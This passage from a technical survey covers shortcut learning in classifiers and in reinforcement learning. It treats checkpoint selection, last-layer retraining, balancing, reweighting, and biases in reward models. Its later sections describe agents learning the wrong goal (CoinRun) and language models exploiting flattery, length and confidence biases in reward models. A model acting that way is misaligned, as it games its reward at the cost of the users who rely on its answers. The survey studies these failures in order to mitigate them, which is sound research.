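1. **Fix the rule before training.** Write down the length of the run, how often to save a checkpoint, the selection score and how to break ties. If average accuracy or precision must stay above some minimum, write that down too. Otherwise it's tempting to change the rule after seeing which checkpoint looks best.

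2. **Complete the run and save checkpoints throughout.** Save them more often near the start, since a pretrained network can change a lot within one pass. A ResNet-50 takes up about 100 megabytes, so storing even 300 copies is cheap. With much larger models, the team can keep only the final checkpoint and the best one so far.

3. **Record accuracy for every group, on both training and validation data.** If minority accuracy is near 100% in training and low in validation, the network has probably memorised those examples. If it is low in both, the network hasn't fitted the minority, and stopping earlier is unlikely to help. Record the number of examples as well, so that nobody mistakes a change of one image for progress.

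4. **Rank the checkpoints after the run has ended.** If the smallest group has few examples, averaging its accuracy over neighbouring checkpoints makes a lucky peak less likely to win. With many groups, the team can average the three worst. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that selecting by this average improved results on all but one of its datasets when there were many groups.

5. **Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds.** The spread between runs can depend on when training stops. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), two forecasting networks gave their most consistent results after four and two passes, and both their errors and the spread grew after that. A spread measured at one length therefore may not hold at another.

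6. **Report the final checkpoint next to the selected one.** Give test accuracy by group for both, for every seed. In the invented run at the start of this section, that means reporting 30% minority accuracy as well as 60%. The difference tells readers how much of the result depends on having group labels for validation.

Without group labels, a team can rank the checkpoints by worst-class accuracy or by accuracy on inferred groups, though both scores have weaknesses. It should keep the checkpoints it doesn't select, because if someone later discovers the shortcut and labels a few hundred minority examples, the team can rank all the checkpoints again without retraining.

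## Retraining on balanced data

Developers can use a few hundred labelled minority examples to rank existing checkpoints and pick the best one, but they can also train on these examples to change the model.

Take the earlier example, in which the core feature is right 90% of the time and standard training gives it a weight of 2.20 and the shortcut 2.94. Suppose the developer continues training on a group-balanced set. Gradient descent moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to the average of

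$$\frac{y\,x_{\text{short}}}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is an example's margin. On the original training data this average is zero, because training has converged. On the balanced set it is −0.34, because the shortcut is now wrong for half of the examples and those have much larger losses. Training lowers the shortcut's weight until it reaches zero, with the core weight back at 2.20. The model is then 90% accurate for any mix of groups.

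### Refitting the last layer

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, and a final linear layer, which weights those numbers to produce an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change only the final layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, is the best-known form of last-layer retraining:

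1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and throw away the final layer.
3. Build a group-balanced set from held-out data. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so this gives 532 pictures.
4. Compute the features of these pictures once, and fit a new final layer by logistic regression:

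$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, far too many for the 532 pictures to determine their weights reliably. The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

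| Test accuracy, worst group (average) | Standard training | The same network, last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Refitting nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets, without using group labels for any training example. It lowered average accuracy by about four points on the image datasets and five on CivilComments.

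The comparison slightly favours refitting, because refitting trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that a team with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model as well as to tune it. That seems right, provided the team keeps some of the data back for model selection.

The examples for refitting should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out data than with reused training data. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised its minority training examples already classifies them correctly, so the new layer can learn little from them about the errors the network makes on unseen pictures.

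### Does standard training learn the core feature?

Refitting the last layer can work only if the frozen features encode the bird and not only the background. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the usual images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Shortcut agrees with label in training | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey background |
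|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It still recognised birds about as well as the other networks when no background conflicted with the type of bird.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned to recognise birds. The researchers therefore also trained small networks on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was harder to classify. When the digit on top predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only that digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to a high level when the bottom half showed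 another digit or a piece of clothing.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether methods designed to protect minority groups learn better features than standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted each model's last layer on balanced data, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, no group-robust method they tried beat standard training by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from how the last layer weights the features.

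Poor worst-group accuracy after long training or without weight decay therefore doesn't always mean that a network lacks the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that many late group DRO checkpoints had poor worst-group accuracy but recovered after refitting, so they still had the feature. Of the networks they compared, one trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it.

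A team that plans to refit a network can use average accuracy as a rough guide to which one to start from, but it shouldn't do so if it plans to use the network as it is. The researchers trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different designs and pretraining. Models with higher average accuracy on the training mix also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The relationship was much less clear before refitting.

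### Where refitting falls short

Results on Waterbirds overstate the case for refitting. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fitted only its last layer on balanced Waterbirds validation data, and got 88.2% on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a bigger collection that includes many of the same bird species, got 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. So on Waterbirds, high accuracy after refitting is weak evidence of what standard training learns in the presence of a shortcut. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on a dataset of satellite images. On CelebA, the gap between randomly initialized and pretrained networks was much smaller.

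Refitting can also fail when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the core feature. In the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core feature with high accuracy when the lower half was a small colour photograph of a car or truck and the digit always matched the label. They could when the correlation was 99%, so even a few exceptions in the training data made a difference.

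In other cases, retraining the last layer fixes only part of the problem. Image networks often classify by texture where people classify by shape. When an image's texture and shape conflicted, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

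Results on chest X-rays are harder to interpret. In the CXR-14 dataset, the shortcut is the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Refitting often failed to improve on standard training, which Izmailov and colleagues take as a sign that the network already weights its features well. But refitting would also fail to help if the network's features contained little information about untreated collapsed lungs.

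### Subsampling, oversampling and weighting

A developer who has group labels for the training data can balance the whole training run instead of just the last layer. There are three simple ways to do it:

- **Subsampling** discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 pictures.
- **Oversampling** keeps everything but draws from each group equally often, so each waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.
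- **Loss weighting** draws examples in their natural proportions and multiplies each loss by $n/(Gn_g)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $G$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the example's group. The factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land.

Oversampling and loss weighting have the same average gradient. The same three techniques can balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels.

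In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and oversampling with more elaborate methods. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and chose the settings and checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy. The table averages worst-group test accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The two columns of losses show how much this accuracy fell when they selected by average accuracy instead, and when they allowed neither early stopping nor strong weight decay.

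| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Points lost, average accuracy selects | Points lost, weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5% | 15.6 | 9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 19.7 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 24.4 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Class oversampling | no | 76.2% | 13.1 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
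| Group oversampling | yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 10.3 | 39 |

Group labels mattered more for selection than for training. The best method that trained without them was only 4.3 points behind group DRO, but every method lost at least 10.4 points when models were selected without them. Part of that loss comes from selecting by average accuracy instead, which was also the worst substitute in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Selecting by worst-class accuracy might have led to a smaller loss. Careful selection also greatly improved standard training, which reached 79.7% on CelebA here, compared with 46.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues.

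Group subsampling was the fastest method and the least dependent on regularisation. This agrees with the theory for linear models, where long training cancels the effect of reweighting but not the effect of removing examples. Oversampling behaves like subsampling only early in training. One pass of 4,795 draws on Waterbirds includes each waterbird on land about 21 times but only 29% of the landbirds on land. Further passes add the rest of the majority, and the repeated minority pictures become easy to memorise.

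Subsampling works less well when the shortcut affects few examples. On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, because negation words are rare and the network needs varied data to learn everything else. Based on the training counts, subsampling would leave about 9,100 of the 206,175 sentence pairs.

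### When class balancing backfires

Balancing the classes can help at first and then stop helping as training continues. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned large pretrained networks without early stopping until they closely fitted the training data. With class oversampling or class weighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe this happens because the network overfits the minority group within the rarer class. On CelebA, oversampling shows the network each of the 1,387 blond men 5.7 times as often as each person who isn't blond. Stopping at a well-chosen point appeared to prevent most of the drop.

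Class subsampling avoids this repetition, but whether it helps depends on where the minority groups are. The counts below are averages over random draws.

| | Before | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 56 (2.5%) |

Class subsampling discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. On CelebA, the larger class has no small group, so subsampling removes no blond men and their share of the data triples. On Waterbirds, it removed 70% of the landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling altogether, but with long training and little tuning it was the best choice on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

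LaBonte and colleagues also propose a compromise that removes part of the larger class, then oversamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This beat all three simple techniques on Waterbirds (81.1%, after reducing the class ratio to 2:1) and on CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1). Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same technique and ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, so a team without group labels could have made the same choices.

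### Retraining with few annotations

Class balancing works better when it is confined to the last layer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refitted the last layer on half of each validation set and varied how they balanced it. (Their CivilComments figures use the four-group version, while those of Kirichenko and colleagues use 16 groups.)

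| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer refitted, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer refitted, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Even refitting without balancing reached 88.0% on Waterbirds because the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so the other datasets are a fairer test of balancing. Balancing the classes was nearly as good as balancing the groups on CivilComments, but much worse on CelebA and MultiNLI.

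The refitting set doesn't need many minority examples to be useful. The researchers started from group-balanced sets and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave, on average, 67% of the improvement over standard training that the fully balanced sets gave. On CelebA, a quarter was 23 blond men in a set of 368 pictures.

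They then tested a method for teams with no separate held-out data. They trained the network on a random 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes both times. This beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points, without using group labels even for model selection. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, where the network seemed to need all the data. The gain elsewhere is surprising because both parts contain the same shortcut in the same proportion, and the researchers don't explain it. Memorisation may partly explain it, since the network hasn't seen the 5% before the refit.

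Their last method, selective last-layer finetuning, reduces the number of class labels needed. The developer compares the finished network with an early checkpoint and has a person label only the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. The developer then adjusts the existing last layer on these examples instead of fitting a new one. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. These results required labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, and sometimes for only 20 examples.

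Disagreement between the two models can find minority examples regardless of which one depends more on the shortcut. This matters on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, so the early model's errors are a poor way to find those examples. Choosing examples by those errors, as Just Train Twice does, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 65.8% there. Choosing examples at random gave 80.5% on CivilComments and 80.2% on CelebA, so much of the improvement comes from lightly adjusting the model on a small set, however the developer picks it. All these versions used group labels to choose their settings.

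### Learning the weights from a clean set

A developer can use a small, trusted validation set to choose example weights instead of setting them by group. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) recalculate the weights at every training step. The loss on training example $i$ is $f_i$, and the loss on example $j$ of the validation set, which has $M$ examples, is $f^v_j$.

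1. Imagine a small step on the current training batch in which example $i$ has weight $\epsilon_i$: $\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i\epsilon_i\nabla f_i(\theta)$.
2. Work out how fast the clean set's loss would fall as each $\epsilon_i$ rises from zero. The answer is proportional to

$$u_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla f^v_j(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_i(\theta).$$

3. Set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
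4. Take the real step with these weights.

An example gets more weight when learning from it would also reduce the loss on the clean set. Training this way takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on rare classes and wrong labels. They trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 4 and 9 apart with up to 200 times as many nines as fours, and a balanced clean set of ten images kept the increase in error to around two points. When they changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a single class, accuracy was 86.7% with ten clean images per class, versus 59.5% for standard training. Standard training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images, achieved much of that gain with less computation, reaching 85.2%. *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2024) also found an advantage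 over standard training on imbalanced classes, but with much lower accuracy than the original.

None of these experiments had a shortcut in the clean set, but the formula for $u_i$ shows what one would do. Suppose the core feature is always right and the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training data. For a linear model with these two features, the gradients of majority and minority examples are perpendicular, so each kind of example gets its weight only from clean examples of the same kind. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the clean set, then

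$$\frac{\text{weight of a minority example}}{\text{weight of a majority example}}=\frac{(1-q)\,b^2}{q\,a^2},$$

where $a=1/(1+e^{m})$ for the majority's margin and $b$ is the same for the minority's. The table gives the result at the start of training, when both features have weight 0, and at a later point where both have weight 1.

| Clean set | Point in training | Minority weight ÷ majority weight | Minority's share of total weight | Shortcut's weight |
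|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced ($q=0.5$) | start | 1 | 5% | rises |
| Balanced | later | 17.6 | 48% | falls |
| Same mix as training ($q=0.95$) | start | 0.05 | 0.3% | rises |
| Same mix as training | later | 0.93 | 4.6% | rises |

When the clean set is balanced, the method counteracts the shortcut once the model begins to depend on it. If the clean set contains the shortcut, the method almost ignores minority examples at first, and even after the model has begun to depend on the shortcut, it gives them slightly less weight than ordinary training would. Ren and colleagues prove that the loss on the clean set never rises if the steps are small enough, but this doesn't stop the model from learning the shortcut when using it is a good way to lower that loss. The clean set therefore has to be free of the shortcut as well as correctly labelled.

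### Keeping retraining and selection data apart

Examples used for retraining can't also provide an unbiased score for model selection. With 2,048 features and 532 pictures, a linear layer can usually fit every label, even random ones. A developer who tuned the penalty $\lambda$ by accuracy on those pictures would tend to choose the weakest penalty, and the model's near-perfect score would not measure how well it classifies new birds. A clean set used to determine example weights has the same problem because it influences every update, so Ren and colleagues kept another 5,000 images for monitoring training and tuning the methods they compared against.

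*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) needs no group labels. It finds images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, and learns which directions in feature space the images share and the network uses to make that prediction. It then retrains the last layer to classify the images correctly while making those directions useless for prediction. These "probe" images come from data the network hasn't seen, because it makes too few revealing mistakes on examples it has memorised. Since the probe images are used both to identify the suspected shortcut and to retrain the layer, a developer needs other data to choose settings such as the number of directions.

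The simplest arrangement is to split the validation set in half. LaBonte and colleagues refitted on one half and used group labels in the other to choose the settings. On Waterbirds, each half has only about 66 waterbirds on land, which raises the standard error at 90% accuracy from 2.6 to 3.7 points. To recover some of the lost data, Kirichenko and colleagues used one half to tune $\lambda$ and then refitted on the whole validation set with $\lambda$ fixed. After that, only the test set can give a fair score for the final model. Cross-validation is another option, and it takes much less computation here than for whole networks because each refit takes only minutes once the features have been computed.

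### Balancing the data and separating the features

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, report that changing the features helps, which suggests that the last layer is not the whole problem. They use three datasets. The first has 100,014 chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is the patient's sex. The other two are handwritten digits, where the shortcut is stroke thickness, and retinal scans.

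Their networks split the features into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the shortcut, and each part has its own linear output. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

where $D$ is a penalty meant to keep information about the shortcut out of $z_1$. They tried three penalties, as well as an adversarial method in which a second classifier tries to predict the shortcut from the features and the network learns to prevent it. They ran each with and without oversampling of the rarer combinations of diagnosis and shortcut.

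The best models combined oversampling with separated features. They were more robust than models trained with oversampling alone and needed a similar amount of computation. Inspecting the features revealed differences between methods that didn't appear in the classification scores. The penalties also differ in principle. Distance correlation and mutual information are zero only if the two parts of the features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent. As Müller and Berens define it, the third penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distributions of the two parts, so it would be close to zero even if they were identical copies.

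This result doesn't contradict the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that specialised training hardly improves the features. Müller and Berens balanced the data while training the whole network and didn't test last-layer retraining, so refitting the last layer might have closed the gap. Their approach also requires a shortcut label for every training image, so a team with only a few hundred such labels can't use it but can still refit a last layer.

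## Shortcuts in language models and agents trained by reward

Every classifier so far learned from a fixed set of examples with right answers attached. Developers often train language models and game-playing agents by reinforcement learning instead: the system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If a model $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $R$ is the reward, training tries to raise

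$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

In training by reward, the model writes the responses it is trained on, so the training data change as the model changes. An agent that always takes the same route gets no feedback on the others. A stored set of validation answers goes out of date, because the current model may no longer write answers like them. The reward often covers a whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps were right or wrong.

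The shortcut can be in the input, such as a phrase that always accompanies one kind of task, or in the environment, such as a goal that is always in the same place. In both cases the reward is correct, and a developer can expose the failure by measuring reward in new conditions. But many language models learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the reward model can contain a shortcut too. A language model that exploits this flaw scores highly, so a developer can't find the problem by measuring that reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between learning the wrong goal from a correct reward and learning from a reward that is itself wrong.

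### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents do on levels they haven't played. But the coin is always at the far right, so the held-out levels contain the same shortcut as the training levels.

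Langosco and colleagues trained agents in this way, normally on 100,000 generated levels, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, far more than the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

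The success rate is easy to misread because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

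The training levels don't have to place the coin in every position. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But a maze task needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the task, and the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general rule.

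The agent's estimate of future reward does not help in choosing a checkpoint. One output of the network chose moves and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The two outputs had also learned different shortcuts. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest in front of the wall.

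### A cue that triggers a search

In language-model agents, a shortcut can affect an intermediate decision without changing the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *Change is Hard* team) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that could call a web search or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath collection, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then tested the model on new DeepMath questions and on a second mathematics collection, GSM8K, asking each question with and without the cue. The table gives the rate of search calls.

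| Cue | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer inside answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Label naming a web index as the source | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| The word "reference" as a tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

For agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

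Accuracy is a poor guide to this behaviour. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised searches by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, while the answer-tag instruction raised searches by 9.5 points and lowered accuracy by 11.8.

The training method helps explain why useless searches survive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, eight in this study, and scores answer $i$ against the others:

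$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If all eight are right and four of them included a pointless search, every $A_i$ is zero and nothing discourages the search. In these runs the problem was worse still, because no training question combined the cue with mathematics.

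Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag cue appeared with factual questions.

| Cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Here 20% counterexamples was not enough but 30% was, whereas in CoinRun 2% made a large difference. The runs were very short, with 30 updates of 64 prompts each, or less than two passes over the questions. Each condition had a single random seed, so the drop between 80% and 70% could easily fall elsewhere in another run.

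Attaching code-related cues to the mathematics questions didn't produce a similar increase in Python calls on factual questions. Validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues think a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. This explanation is plausible, but because the agent improved on only one task, the experiment can't separate competence from other differences between search and Python. The meaning of the cue matters too, since code-related cues attached to factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points.

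### Rewarding the decision to use a tool

The remedy they tested gives feedback on each tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether the question could be answered correctly without the tool, and each unnecessary call costs half a point:

$$r^{\text{total}}=r^{\text{task}}-0.5\,k,$$

where $r^{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is the number of calls judged unnecessary. In the example of eight right answers, the four with a search now get 0.5 instead of 1. Their $A_i$ becomes $-1$ and that of the others $+1$, so training discourages the search.

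Agents trained with this reward searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics questions, with or without the cue. Their accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a cue, but on DeepMath with the web-index label it was lower, at 55.2% compared with 59.0%.

An agent that had stopped searching would also pass this test. The published results for the remedy cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires a search. This matters because the penalty is large. If the judge wrongly labels a useful search unnecessary, searching increases the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points.

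### Why reward models favour surface features

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. If the model gives the answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between two answers, so length gets some weight if longer answers win more often in the training data.

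In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in a widely used preference dataset. When only one of two answers had a list format, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. To test how such features affected models' choices, they rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, and in more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness.

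Not every such preference is a mistake. People liked the list format too, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer, and sometimes ask for, more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Length is therefore a shortcut only when it adds nothing the user wanted, and a reward model that ignored length completely could also be wrong.

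### What held-out preference accuracy misses

Researchers usually score a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which may contain the same surface clues as the training pairs. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text data, found such clues in RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models. In its safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. In another part, nine of the ten strongest clues concerned length or formatting, mostly in the rejected answer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) similarly found that text-only versions of reward models that judge text about images kept an unreasonably high accuracy.

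A model can also lead such a benchmark and still have these faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of RewardBench2. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they made a right answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length (184) and a padded right one (477).

An older reward model did no better than chance when both answers had ordinary lengths, but much better when the right answer was padded. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. All five models also favoured confident answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with an expression of doubt, and a wrong answer scored higher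 when it was stated directly.

### Edited pairs and ties

Fine-tuning on edited preference pairs can correct a reward model, but the results are mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and fine-tuned the reward model on the edited pairs. The model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average.

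| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List format | +4.7 |

Each feature had 100 human-judged pairs, so the last three changes could be partly noise. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, hardly changed, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer the corrected model.

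The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured these features no more than people did. This is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so training on the pairs teaches the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. The rewriting can also change an answer's quality by accident.

Ties avoid the first problem. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the shortcut, and each has the same chance of being labelled the winner. *Selective Tie Learning* adds them to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. More ordinary pairs from the same source wouldn't remove the shortcut. If the model's implied rewards for the two tied answers differ by $m$, the average loss is

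$$\ell(m)=\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-m})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. The push towards zero is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a difference of 2 has nearly eight times the effect of one with a difference of 0.2. A developer can therefore save training time by selecting the ties with the largest differences.

The paper tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks, using test data in which the shortcut favored the wrong answer. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on a task about choosing hotels and 68.4% on one where the shortcut was the number of emojis. With 500 random ties, it was 74.6% and 59.3%. The researchers controlled the shortcuts in both tasks, so they could construct exact or nearly exact ties. Such ties are much harder to construct for flattery or vagueness in ordinary text.

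### When a fix moves the problem

Correcting one feature of the reward can make the language model exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
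| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence (right against wrong answers) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage.

A test on stored answers can miss it too. In theory, the best model for a reward $R$ gives each answer a probability proportional to

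$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

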